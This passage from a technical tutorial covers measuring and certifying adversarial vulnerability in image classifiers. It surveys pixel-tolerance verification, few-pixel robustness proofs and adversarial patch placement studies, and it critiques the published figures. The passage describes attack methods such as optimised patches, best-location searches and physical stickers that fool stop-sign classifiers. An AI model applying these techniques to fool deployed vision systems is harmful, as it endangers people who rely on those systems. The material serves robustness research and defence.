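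Maps can carry over between similar attacks. In the revised work of Zhao and colleagues, maps trained on one of PGD, BIM and AutoAttack also worked for the other two on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, with accuracy never above 1.6% at β = 0.3. This is a mild test of transfer, because all three attacks make small changes under the same L-infinity limit and mostly follow the gradient.

An attack with a different kind of budget can make such a map misleading. The dense attack on the four-pixel classifier, with a budget of 0.2, fails if pixel b keeps its original value, so a defender might protect b. An attacker who can change one pixel by any amount would instead raise c by slightly more than 0.4.

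## Proving how far each pixel can move

When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the search missed one. For example, one of the ballot classifiers seemed secure until the attack optimized the margin instead of the loss. If a stronger attack also fails, there is less doubt, but an even stronger one might still succeed.

A verifier is a program that can prove that every image in a limited region gets the same answer. It computes a lower bound on the margin across the region, and if that bound is above zero, the answer cannot change there. The bound is usually lower than the true minimum, so a verifier can fail on a region that is safe. The true limit on how far the pixels can move lies between the largest change a verifier has certified and the smallest successful attack.

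One of the MNIST networks in *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) had 512 hidden units and was trained to resist changes to a few pixels. The researchers took 100 test images that it classified correctly, collected successful attacks, and then tried to prove the remaining images safe, with a limit of 30 minutes per image.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Images with a known attack | Images proved safe | Undecided |
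|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 70 | 2 |
| 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 |
| 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 |

The network withstands six-pixel changes on between 29 and 46 images. The verifier proved this for 29, and someone who ran only the attacks would report 46. For the 17 undecided images, there is no way to tell whether the attack was too weak to find a successful change or the verifier was too weak to rule one out.

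The guarantee also depends on correct code. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a verification library, marked some images as verified even though the researchers already had successful attacks on those images. The mathematics was sound, but the code was written for input values between 0 and 1, and some of the networks took rescaled inputs. Attacking a region even after proving it safe is a useful check on the software.

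### The largest safe box

The safe box that Liu and colleagues look for is the one with the largest volume, which is also the one with the largest product of the pixels' tolerances εᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle numerically:

maximise Σᵢ log εᵢ, subject to z_c − z_j ≥ δ for every wrong class j and every image in the box

Here z_c is the score of the correct class, z_j is the score of another class, and δ is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls without limit as a tolerance approaches zero, so every pixel's tolerance stays above zero.

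The objective also determines how much of the available margin each pixel uses. Let sᵢ be the rate at which the proven margin shrinks as pixel i's tolerance εᵢ grows. If a single wrong class limits the box, the best box has the same value of εᵢ·sᵢ for every pixel. A pixel that shrinks the margin twice as fast as another therefore gets half the tolerance.

Computing the exact range of a deep network's scores over a box is usually infeasible, so the method bounds the scores instead. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and this sum can move by at most Σᵢ|wᵢ|εᵢ in either direction. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If the unit's whole range [l, u] lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and causes no error. If the range includes zero, Liu and colleagues enclose the ReLU between two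 parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line is higher by −ul/(u − l). For a range from −0.2 to 0.2, the slope is 0.5 and the gap between the lines is 0.1.

With every ReLU enclosed this way, each later value in the network is a linear function of the pixels plus an error with known bounds. A simpler method passes only the lowest and highest value of each unit to the next layer. Two small networks show that neither method is always better. Let h = x₁ − x₂, where both pixels start at the same value and each can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, so h ranges from −0.2 to 0.2.

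| Output of the network | True range | Parallel lines | Lowest and highest values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h) | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |

In the second network, the two ReLUs cannot both be large, and only the parallel lines preserve that constraint. Liu and colleagues compute both bounds for every unit and keep the tighter one.

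If all pixels shared one tolerance, a binary search would find it. With 784 separate tolerances, the search can instead use the gradient of the bounds with respect to each tolerance. Liu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty to the objective when the upper bound for a wrong class comes too close to the lower bound for the correct class. They run gradient descent on the combined objective, adjust the weight of each penalty, and repeat. Finally, they multiply all the tolerances by 0.99 until every constraint holds. The guarantee depends on this last check, so a poor search can make the box smaller but can't invalidate the guarantee.

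### How large the boxes are

The next table gives the average results for networks with three hidden layers, each with 300 units for MNIST and 1,024 for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training used PGD attacks with a budget of 0.1. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 here equals 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and training | Accuracy | One shared tolerance | Per-pixel tolerances (geometric mean) | Per-pixel mean in steps of an 8-bit image |
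|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.0% | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 4.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.9% | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 17.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 3.9 |
| SVHN, standard | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 0.9 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 3.6 |

The last column gives the tolerances in steps, with 255 steps between black and white. For the standard SVHN model, the shared tolerance is about a quarter of a step. Since pixel values in an 8-bit image change only in whole steps, the box it defines usually contains no 8-bit image except the original.

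The gain from separate tolerances is modest for standard models on MNIST and much larger after adversarial training. The geometric mean of the tolerances is a more sensible measure of this gain than volume, because a box with sides 13% longer in 784 dimensions has more than 10⁴¹ times the volume. But the geometric mean doesn't show that some pixels get smaller tolerances than they would if all pixels shared one. In a small experiment with two-dimensional points, the best rectangle was sometimes much longer than the best square in one direction and narrower in the other.

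In one MNIST image, some pixels had tolerances of about 0.4 for an adversarially trained model, four times the perturbation budget used in its training. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models rely on fewer pixels and ignore irrelevant ones.

### Reading the maps

To see whether the tolerances make visual sense, Liu and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish the digit "1" from "7", one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The standard model's maps were noisy. The adversarially trained model's maps matched what a person would expect, with small tolerances in the upper middle, where a "7" has a horizontal stroke and a "1" does not, and large tolerances along the vertical stroke that both digits share. The paper includes similar maps for "3" against "8" and "1" against "2".

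The maps' brightness scale exaggerates the contrast between the two models. Each pixel's brightness is 1 − 5ε, so a tolerance of 0.035, typical of a standard MNIST model, appears as a light grey of 0.83, and every tolerance above 0.2 appears black. Any pattern in the standard model's map is therefore limited to a narrow range of light greys. Scaling each map to its own range would give a fairer comparison of the patterns, though not of the sizes of the tolerances.

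The black border of MNIST images could also produce much of the pattern. Pixels near the edge have the same value in every training image, so standard training gives their weights into a given first-layer unit identical updates. Unless training also shrinks the weights, the differences between them stay as random as they were at the start. The noise in the standard model's map may partly be this leftover randomness. PGD changes the border pixels, so adversarial training penalizes their influence, which lets their tolerances grow and increases the volume of the box. Ignoring the border is a real gain, but a network can learn to do it without learning much about digits.

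The border matters for the similarity between maps too. Because the mean cosine similarities were so high, 0.977 for the standard MNIST model and 0.996 for the adversarially trained one, Liu and colleagues take the shared shape of the maps as a measure of pixel robustness that does not depend on the data. However, their comparison figure of 0.75 for random maps assumes values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For two unrelated maps with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected similarity is about

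μ² / (μ² + σ²)

Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 give (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75. If the tolerances vary by only 15% around their mean, the formula gives 0.978 even when the maps share no pattern. The standard model's 0.977 is therefore weak evidence of a shared pattern unless its maps vary much more than that. The adversarially trained model's 0.996 is stronger evidence because its tolerances are much more spread out, but a border that looks the same in every map would raise that figure. Subtracting each map's mean and comparing only the central pixels would fix both problems.

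Adversarial training also did not always raise mean similarity, which fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.981 to 0.975. But the similarity of the least similar pair rose in all five comparisons, most sharply for the smallest MNIST network, from 0.230 to 0.916.

All these networks were small and fully connected, meaning every unit in a layer receives every value from the previous layer. Liu and colleagues explain how to extend the method to convolutional networks but report no results for them.

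#### When the map shows the proof

A pixel can have a small tolerance because it is vulnerable or because the proof is loose for it. Suppose two pixels have the same real effect on the margin, but one mainly feeds units whose values are near zero. Moving that pixel widens the gap between the parallel lines, so the proven margin shrinks faster and the pixel gets a smaller tolerance. Liu and colleagues note that their bounds loosen with larger tolerances and deeper networks.

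Their constraint adds a second distortion by subtracting the highest possible score of the wrong class from the lowest possible score of the correct class, although the two may never occur in the same image. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the correct score at a rate of 5 and the wrong score at a rate of 4.9. The margin changes at a rate of only 0.1, but bounding the scores separately lowers the guaranteed margin by 9.9 per unit of tolerance. The map would then show a nearly harmless pixel as one of the most fragile. Bounding the difference between the scores directly, as Deng and colleagues do, avoids this.

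A rough way to check how loose the proof is is to multiply all the tolerances by a common factor and raise it until PGD finds an image that the classifier gets wrong. If the attack succeeds at 1.2 times the certified size, the box is close to the largest safe box with the same proportions. If it succeeds only at 10 times, either the attack is weak or the proof is loose, and the map may reflect the proof more than the classifier. Liu and colleagues compared their boxes with the true boundary only in the two-dimensional experiment, where the fit was reasonably tight.

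#### What a tolerance does not mean

The tolerances hold for all the pixels moving together, each in its worst direction, so the pixels share one margin. Moving a single pixel by its tolerance therefore need not flip the answer. In a linear classifier with 784 pixels, each pixel gets 1/784 of the margin. A pixel with a tolerance of 0.035 would have to move by 27 to flip the answer alone, but pixel values span a range of only 2. In the four-pixel classifier, pixel a has the smallest tolerance but cannot flip the answer alone either.

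The tolerances also depend on the choice to maximise volume. If we maximised their sum instead, the entire margin of a linear classifier would go to the pixel with the smallest weight. This box would also be valid, but its map would look very different.

To certify how far a single pixel can move alone, one can set every other pixel's tolerance to zero and search for the largest tolerance the verifier accepts for that pixel. This takes a separate search for each pixel, but the result is much closer to what people tend to assume a tolerance map shows. It is still a lower limit, so the pixel may be able to move further.

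A box also treats every combination of changes as equally possible. Liu and colleagues suggest tilting the box to follow correlations between pixels. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) used correlations to shape the perturbations in adversarial training for malware, credit-risk and spam classifiers. The resulting models resisted realistic attacks better than models trained with equal budgets. In some versions of the method, more important features get larger budgets, the opposite of a tolerance map. It helps to check whether a map of uneven "epsilons" shows the changes allowed in training or the tolerances proved afterwards.

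### Proofs for changes to a few pixels

Even a tolerance of 0.14 does not protect against an attacker who turns a few pixels fully white. A proof against this attack must cover any choice of t pixels and any values for them, with the rest of the image fixed. When t is 1, 1,024 proofs cover a CIFAR-10 image, one for each pixel position. Each proof leaves the pixel's three colour values free, so it replaces 16.8 million separate colour tests.

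When several pixels can change at once, the main difficulty is the number of ways to choose them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives 15.6 billion sets of four, 2.4 trillion sets of five and about 320 trillion sets of six. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same whatever values 50 given pixels take also covers all 230,300 sets of four among them. If no set were covered twice, about 68,000 such proofs would cover every set of four in the image.

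Some overlap is unavoidable, and keeping it small is a known problem in combinatorics. A collection of larger sets that includes every small set at least once is a covering design. For example, seven sets of three can cover all 21 pairs of the seven points A to G:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, uses such designs. It samples sets of different sizes to estimate how often a fast verifier can prove them safe and how long that takes, then chooses the set sizes that should minimise the total time. When the fast verifier fails on a set, Calzone splits the set into smaller ones. If a failing set has only t pixels, Calzone uses an exact but slow solver instead. The final answer is therefore exact if Calzone finishes, but with t = 5 it often did not finish within five hours.

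*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which needs fewer sets. The best known designs exist only for certain numbers of points, so CoVerD takes a design with too many points and deletes the surplus from every set. If only points A to D of the example remain, the sets become ABC, AD, BD, CD and three single points, which still cover every pair. The sets now differ in size, which the verifier allows. CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five, and it proved some images safe against six-pixel changes within 42 minutes.

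#### How a pixel's contribution enters the bound

Both tools ask the fast verifier for more than they need. To rule out changes to any four of 50 pixels, they try to prove that all 50 may change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, show how to count only the changes that are allowed. The verifier already has a linear bound on each unit, with a weight wᵢ for each pixel. The most that pixel i can lower this bound is its contribution:

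dᵢ = min( wᵢ(hᵢ − xᵢ), wᵢ(lᵢ − xᵢ) )

where lᵢ and hᵢ are the lowest and highest values the pixel can take. For a colour pixel, the contributions of the three channels add up. The lowest value of the bound is its value at the original image plus the t most negative contributions.

In the paper's example, the bound is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, the pixels have the values −0.3, 0 and 0.65, and each can range from −1 to 1. The bound starts at 3.95, and changing the pixels can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. If all three may change, it can fall to −12, but if only two may change, it can fall only to −10.6. Small improvements like this at every unit add up through the layers. In the example's small network, they raised the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, and the proof succeeded.

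A pixel's contribution is a slope multiplied by how far the pixel can move, as in the corrected gradient score. But the slope comes from a bound that holds over the whole region, so it includes that bound's looseness. Each unit has its own list of contributions, and the list for the final margin is closest to a vulnerability map.

The convex hull in the title is the smallest region without dents that contains every allowed image. A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the allowed images, so minimizing over the hull adds no error. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the hull is the overlap between the box of all valid images and a stretched L1 ball. In high dimensions, the stretched ball alone has almost the same volume as the hull, but its bound is far worse because it multiplies the largest contribution by t. In the example, the bound falls to −19.15. Volume is therefore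 a poor guide to how useful a region is for a proof, which is another reason to be cautious about the volumes of the per-pixel boxes.

Even this improved bound is weak when it has to cover a whole image in one step. An exact verifier showed that 94 of 97 correctly classified images were safe from any change to a single pixel on a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 units, as were 61 of 70 images on a CIFAR-10 network. The bound alone proved none of these images safe. A map drawn directly from such bounds could therefore mark pixels as possibly vulnerable in images where no pixel is. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used the bound inside CoVerD, on sets of at most 200 pixels, it made the hardest proofs 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast. With the bound, CoVerD handled changes to six pixels on a network of 3,604 units and to three pixels on the network of 34,688, where the slowest image took about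 3.6 hours on eight GPUs.

#### Fixing some of the changed pixels

FocusBranch, the method of Deng and colleagues, instead splits the problem into tasks, each defined by a set of pixels S and a number n. Each task covers the attacks that change at most t − n pixels outside S. The bound uses the n largest contributions inside S and the t − n largest among all the remaining pixels.

Suppose the margin is 0.8, two pixels may change, and pixels p, q, r and s can reduce the margin by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The two largest reductions add up to 0.9, so a proof for the whole image fails. FocusBranch can then create one task for each pixel, in which that pixel changes along with any one other. The margin falls by at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 in the task for r and at most 0.6 in the task for s, so both proofs succeed and rule out every pair that includes r or s. Only the pair of p and q remains,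 and the exact solver can check it. In a deep network, the bounds usually also tighten as the task narrows, so a pair that can't be ruled out at first may later be proved safe.

FocusBranch samples tasks of different kinds before it starts and chooses the plan it estimates will be fastest. For five-pixel changes, Deng and colleagues had 740 combinations of network and image with no known attack. FocusBranch proved 641 of them safe, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the convex-hull bound and 100 for the original CoVerD. Part of the gain comes from processing many tasks at once on the graphics processors. With that switched off for five and six pixels, FocusBranch still proved more cases safe on fully connected networks (292 to 197), but slightly fewer on convolutional networks (140 to 155).

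The largest network was again the one with 34,688 units. Against three-pixel changes, with a limit of one hour, FocusBranch proved eight of nine images safe and the convex-hull version of CoVerD proved seven. For six-pixel changes, the largest networks had 4,504 units, and FocusBranch proved 41 of 68 images safe on the MNIST network but only 4 of 47 on the Fashion-MNIST one. On a CIFAR-10 network of 4,852 units, it proved four of five images safe against three-pixel changes. Photographs of 224 by 224 pixels are well beyond these methods, since each has about 21 trillion sets of three pixels and the networks that classify them are far larger.

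Deng and colleagues use the tasks only to decide whether an image is safe, but the single-pixel tasks could also produce a map. If the task for pixel v succeeds, no attack on up to t pixels that includes v can work. This guarantee covers every value of v and every choice of the other pixels, while neither a one-pixel scan nor a tolerance map covers both. However, a task can succeed only if the image is safe from every attack on t − 1 pixels. The map would therefore be most informative at the smallest t for which an attack exists, where it would separate the pixels that cannot take part in an attack from those that might.

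## Mapping vulnerability with small patches

One-pixel maps are blank for most large photographs, since the one-pixel search of Zhao, Huang and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on only 10.7% of ImageNet images. When the search could change a 4-by-4-pixel square instead, it fooled ResNet-50 on 28% of 100 images, and the rate for AlexNet rose from 11.7% to 40%. On CIFAR-10, 2-by-2-pixel squares raised the rate for ResNet-18 from 28.4% to 51.2%.

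Attacks on real objects also change whole areas of the image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) studied printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign, in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. The frames cover 6.5% of the photograph. Such an attacker has to avoid suspicion, which limits the size of the covered area but not necessarily its shape or position. A simple model of these attacks is a patch, a block of neighbouring pixels that replaces part of the image.

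Robustness to small changes in every pixel does not reliably carry over to patches, so robustness to patches has to be measured directly. Wu and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier and one adversarially trained with a budget of 16/255 on face photographs. When an attack patch covered 5% of the photograph, the ordinary classifier was right 80.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 48.3%. When the patch covered 20%, the ordinary classifier was right 9.8% of the time and the adversarially trained one 23.5%.

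### Sliding a patch over the image

The basic procedure needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Choose the patch's size and contents, which may be an attack pattern or a plain colour.
2. Paste it at the first position on a grid and run the classifier.
3. Record the label, the confidence in the correct class and, if available, the margin.
4. Move the patch by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the image.

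Once the prediction changes from the correct class to another, confidence in the winning class no longer measures how far confidence in the correct class has fallen, so it can't be used as a substitute.

A patch of side s moving in steps of t pixels fits inside an image of side N at (⌊(N − s)/t⌋ + 1)² positions. For a 50 by 50 patch moving in steps of two pixels over a 224 by 224 photograph, that is 7,744 positions. At the 790 runs per second implied by the earlier ResNet-50 timings, computing the map takes about ten seconds.

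The resulting map has one score per patch position. Averaging the scores of all the patches that cover each pixel gives a blurred pixel map. If a single pixel is decisive, every patch that covers it scores highly, so with a 50 by 50 patch the high scores spread over a square 99 pixels wide.

### PatchMap

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) applied this procedure on a large scale to make PatchMap, a public dataset. They pasted ten fixed attack patches at three sizes (50, 25 and 10 pixels wide), without rotation, onto ImageNet validation images. The patches move in two-pixel steps over a 112 by 112 grid, which gives 12,544 positions. The classifier is a ResNet-50 with standard training.

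The preprint credits the patches to the wrong researchers. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made them for *ImageNet-Patch*, designing each to push a classifier towards one class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". They optimised each patch on 20 images against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, while rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 68 pixels from the centre. They did not optimise the patches close to the edges of the image, so a weak effect there may come from how the patches were made and not from the classifier.

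PatchMap comes with several measures, all of which use only images that the classifier gets right without a patch. Let fooledᵢ(k, l) be 1 if the patch at grid position (k, l) changes the answer for image i, and 0 otherwise. The success rate at one location, over N images, is

ASR(k, l) = (1/N) Σᵢ fooledᵢ(k, l)

This gives a heat map for the whole set of images. To describe how much each image depends on the location, let Fᵢ be the fraction of positions at which the patch fools image i. Then

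ASR_q = share of images with Fᵢ > q

With q = 0, this is the share of images for which at least one location works. The worst-case confidence drop for image i is the largest fall in the confidence in the correct class, y:

Δconfᵢ = max over (k, l) of [ p(y | original image) − p(y | image with the patch at (k, l)) ]

Suppose a patch fools one image at 80% of positions, a second at 10% and a third at none. ASR₀ is then 67%, and ASR₀.₅ is 33%. A randomly placed patch succeeds 30% of the time. This equals both the average of the heat map and the area under the curve of ASR_q from q = 0 to 1. The same patch can therefore have a much higher success rate at the best location than at a random one.

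The next table gives the published results for the two patches in the first release.

| Patch size | Share of the image | Fooled at some location: "plate" | Fooled at some location: "guitar" | Mean worst-case confidence drop: "plate" | Mean worst-case confidence drop: "guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 84% | 94% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 79% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.48 |

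At a random location, the 50 by 50 "plate" patch fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images and the "guitar" patch on 32%. The "plate" patch is therefore the stronger attack unless the attacker can pick the best location, in which case the "guitar" patch is stronger.

#### Corrections to the published figures

A 10 by 10 patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%. The preprint describes this as barely 2%, but a patch covering 2% would be about 32 pixels wide.

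The reported number of runs is also far too small for the experiment described. Fifty thousand images, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions would require 18.8 billion runs, but the preprint reports 110 million. Kimhi and colleagues attribute the difference to batching and to skipping patches that stick out of the frame. But batching does not reduce the number of images the classifier has to process, and skipping removes only about a fifth of the positions.

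The journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) resolves most of this. According to its comparison table, the first release covers 2,000 images and two patches. That makes 150.5 million runs, or about 118 million without the placements where the patch extends past the image edge. The stated file size of about 1.5 GB also fits this smaller set, since the full design would need roughly 150 GB before compression. But other parts of the journal version still describe 50,000 images and ten patches.

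The two patches are not typical of the ten. Kimhi and colleagues told a reviewer that they chose them after testing all ten on 50 images, where the best-location rates ranged from 76% to 94%. The "plate" and "guitar" patches had the two highest rates, 84% and 94%. These are identical to their rates in the main results, so it is unclear whether the main figures describe the larger set of images.

Trying many positions also inflates the best-location rate. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping the answer, at least one of 12,544 attempts would succeed 71% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring positions give similar results, but the example shows how an almost harmless patch can have a high best-location rate. That rate is a fair measure for an attacker who can try every position. A map of the classifier's weak regions also needs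 ASR_q, for instance at q = 1%, which requires the patch to work at more than 125 positions.

The formula divides by all 12,544 positions, but a 50 by 50 patch fits inside the frame at only 7,744 of them. If the other positions count as failed attacks, the measured success rate for an image cannot exceed 62%, even if the patch works everywhere it fits.

### Letting a segmentation model choose the place

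Kimhi and colleagues also tried to find good positions without running the classifier. They used DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation model that labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, or as background. They computed one minus the background probability at every pixel and put the patch where the sum of these values under it was largest. They compared this with a random position and with the best of four fixed offsets from the image centre. The table gives the attack success rates for the 50 by 50 "plate" patch.

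| Classifier | Guided by segmentation | Random | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Guided placement does better than random placement in every row, but the abstract overstates the gain. It reports an improvement of 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement, and the text gives 8 as the average over random placement. In the full results, which include other patches and a smaller size, the gain over random placement is never more than 7 points. The best location fools the standard ResNet-50 on 84% of images, and guided placement achieves only about a sixth of the possible gain over a random position.

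The confidence figures in the journal version also conflict, with an average drop for this patch of 0.69 at the guided position and 0.62 at the worst position. The drop at one position can't exceed the largest drop over all positions, so the two figures must come from different images or different calculations.

The differences between the rows also can't be read as differences in general vulnerability, because Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches partly against ResNet-18 but not against ResNet-50.

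Placing patches on the object may also help less when their contents were optimised for other positions. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) tested transparent patches and found only a slight, statistically non-significant gain from placing them at positions of high saliency. The patches generally worked best at the kind of position they were optimised for.

### Separating the patch from what it covers

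A patch adds its own pattern to an image and hides whatever was beneath it. If it covers a dog's head, the classifier may fail because the head is hidden, and any sticker of that size would have the same effect.

The usual control is a plain grey patch of the same size at the same positions. Suppose the margin is 2.0 without a patch, 0.5 with a grey patch and −0.5 with the attack patch. Only the attack patch flips the answer, but covering the pixels accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 drop in margin and the pattern for only 1.0. At another position, the grey patch might flip the answer by itself. A map that shows only the attack patch would mark both positions in the same way, and PatchMap has no plain-patch control to tell them apart.

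The choice of control matters because a grey square is itself an unusual object. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reported that blanking out parts of an image biased the predictions of ResNets. Blurring the region instead reduced the bias without removing it, and a blurred region still contains some of the original information. If a position looks vulnerable with grey, blurred and random patches, the classifier probably depends on the pixels there. If only the grey patch has an effect, the square itself may be the cause.

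Random patches also show how much an optimised pattern adds. In *TAPDreamer* (2026), a study of attacks on models that control robots, enlarging an optimised patch from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image cut the robot's task success rate from 65.60% to 3.85%. Enlarging a random patch by the same amount cut it only from 90.80% to 89.25%, so nearly all of the damage came from the optimised pattern.

The balance may be different for adversarially trained classifiers. One such network tested by Pintor and colleagues fell from 53.5% accuracy to 38.5% with the attack patches, but it predicted the patch's target class on only 0.3% of images. This would be consistent with the patches causing errors through occlusion or distraction, and testing a grey patch at the same positions would help to tell which.

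### Optimising the patch at each position

Testing a fixed patch shows where that pattern works, but may reveal little about where a different pattern would. In *TAPDreamer*, when a patch optimised for the upper-left corner was moved unchanged to the other corners, the robot still succeeded 93.5% to 95% of the time, close to the results for random patches. New patches optimised separately for each corner reduced success to zero at all four. A map made by sliding the first patch would therefore have marked three equally vulnerable corners as safe.

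Running an attack at every position is the most thorough approach, but it takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. They slide a grey rectangle over the image to find the position with the highest loss, then run PGD on the pixels inside that rectangle. With a 70 by 70 rectangle moved five pixels at a time, a 224 by 224 image has 961 positions. Running 30 steps of PGD at each would take 28,830 gradient steps, whereas the two-stage search takes 961 forward passes and 30 gradient steps.

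They also tested a shortcut that adds up the squared input gradients inside each rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the highest-ranked positions, 30 for faces and 10 for traffic signs. Classifiers trained against the full search were right on 90.5% of attacked stop signs, compared with 84% for those trained with the shortcut. This suggests that the gradient misses some of the worst positions, but the evidence is indirect because the figures are for the trained classifiers, not the positions.

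A grey probe can also miss vulnerable positions, since an attack pattern may work well where covering the image does little. *InfraQR* (2026), which concerns attacks on infrared image models, uses a grey probe to avoid favouring any particular pattern. It tests the probe at 16 positions around the border and places the attack patch where the probe does the most harm. This is a sensible way to choose one position, but the 16 scores measure sensitivity to occlusion rather than to attack.

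### Vulnerable Region Discovery

Zhao, Huang and colleagues search for a patch's contents and position together. In their method, the Vulnerable Region Discovery Attack, nearby candidates share their reward. After each round, the method pools old and new candidates and drops the half with the lowest shared scores, but always keeps the candidate with the best unshared score.

When the search ends, the method applies each surviving change to its own copy of the image and discards those that leave the answer unchanged. Each remaining pixel's score is the fall in confidence in the correct class. These pixels form the vulnerable region, which can include background as well as the object. The map omits a pixel that lowers the confidence from 99% to 51% without flipping the answer, but gives a score of 0.05 to one that flips it by lowering the confidence from 40% to 35%. The published heat maps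 are smoothed with a Gaussian filter, so the coloured areas extend beyond the pixels found.

For the patch version, each candidate contains the patch's position and a separate colour for each of its pixels, which makes 14 numbers for a 2 by 2 patch and 50 for a 4 by 4 patch. The successful 4 by 4 patches together covered an average of 1,920 pixels, or 3.8% of the photograph, in each image on which they fooled ResNet-50, compared with 21.6 pixels for the one-pixel search. The two areas are not comparable because a single decisive pixel can make every 4 by 4 patch that contains it succeed, and those patches together cover 49 pixels.

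Zhao, Huang and colleagues compare their one-pixel map with maps made from PGD, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and the sparse attack RSAttack. For these three attacks, they divide the total fall in confidence equally among the changed pixels. PGD changes the whole image, so its map is nearly uniform, while the one-pixel map shows distinct regions.

The comparison is unfair to the other attacks because equal shares remove the differences between the changed pixels. In the dense attack on the four-pixel classifier, equal shares would assign each pixel 0.23 of the fall in the margin, although pixel c removed 0.4 and pixel d only 0.02. Multiplying gradient by change would recover those differences. The published comparison also shows only example maps, without measuring how accurate each one is. It shows that equal sharing is uninformative, but not that dense attacks can't reveal vulnerable regions.

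### Choosing the size of the region

If the map is meant to represent a physical attack, the patch should have the size of the sticker as it appears in the photograph. Without such a constraint, several sizes are better than one. A very small patch seldom flips the answer and a very large one flips it almost everywhere, so a map of flips loses its contrast at both ends. Wu and colleagues' ordinary face classifier shows how quickly this happens with randomly placed attack patches:

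| Share of the image covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |

At a patch size of 25%, the attack succeeds at nearly every position, so the map doesn't show which places are weak. A map of margins still has some contrast at all of these sizes.

Each patch size needs its own optimised pattern. Kimhi and colleagues shrank patches that Pintor and colleagues had optimised at 50 by 50 pixels, so the fall in the best-location rate from 84% to 69% reflects both the smaller area and the use of a pattern optimised for a larger one. A patch optimised at 10 by 10 pixels might do considerably more damage.

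The step should be small compared with the patch. Kimhi and colleagues found that steps of one and two pixels gave practically the same maps on 50 images, which supports using steps of two for 50 by 50 patches, the only size they tested. They attributed the result to the stride of two in ResNet-50's first layer, but this explanation is doubtful. With a stride of two, moving the patch by one pixel changes its alignment with the first layer's grid, and steps of two never test the other alignment. For a 10 by 10 patch, a few images are worth checking with steps of one.

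The patch's shape seems to matter less, at least on large images. Wu and colleagues trained face classifiers against rectangles of 100 by 50 and 70 by 70 pixels, which have nearly equal areas, and found that the classifiers resisted the eyeglass attack about equally well. For traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, training against 7 by 7 squares worked better than training against 10 by 5 rectangles.

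## Checking that a map is right

No one knows the true vulnerability of every pixel for a deep network, so the only way to test a map is to run checks that a wrong map would probably fail. The quick checks should come first, since a mistake in how images are fed to the classifier invalidates everything computed afterwards.

### The input pipeline

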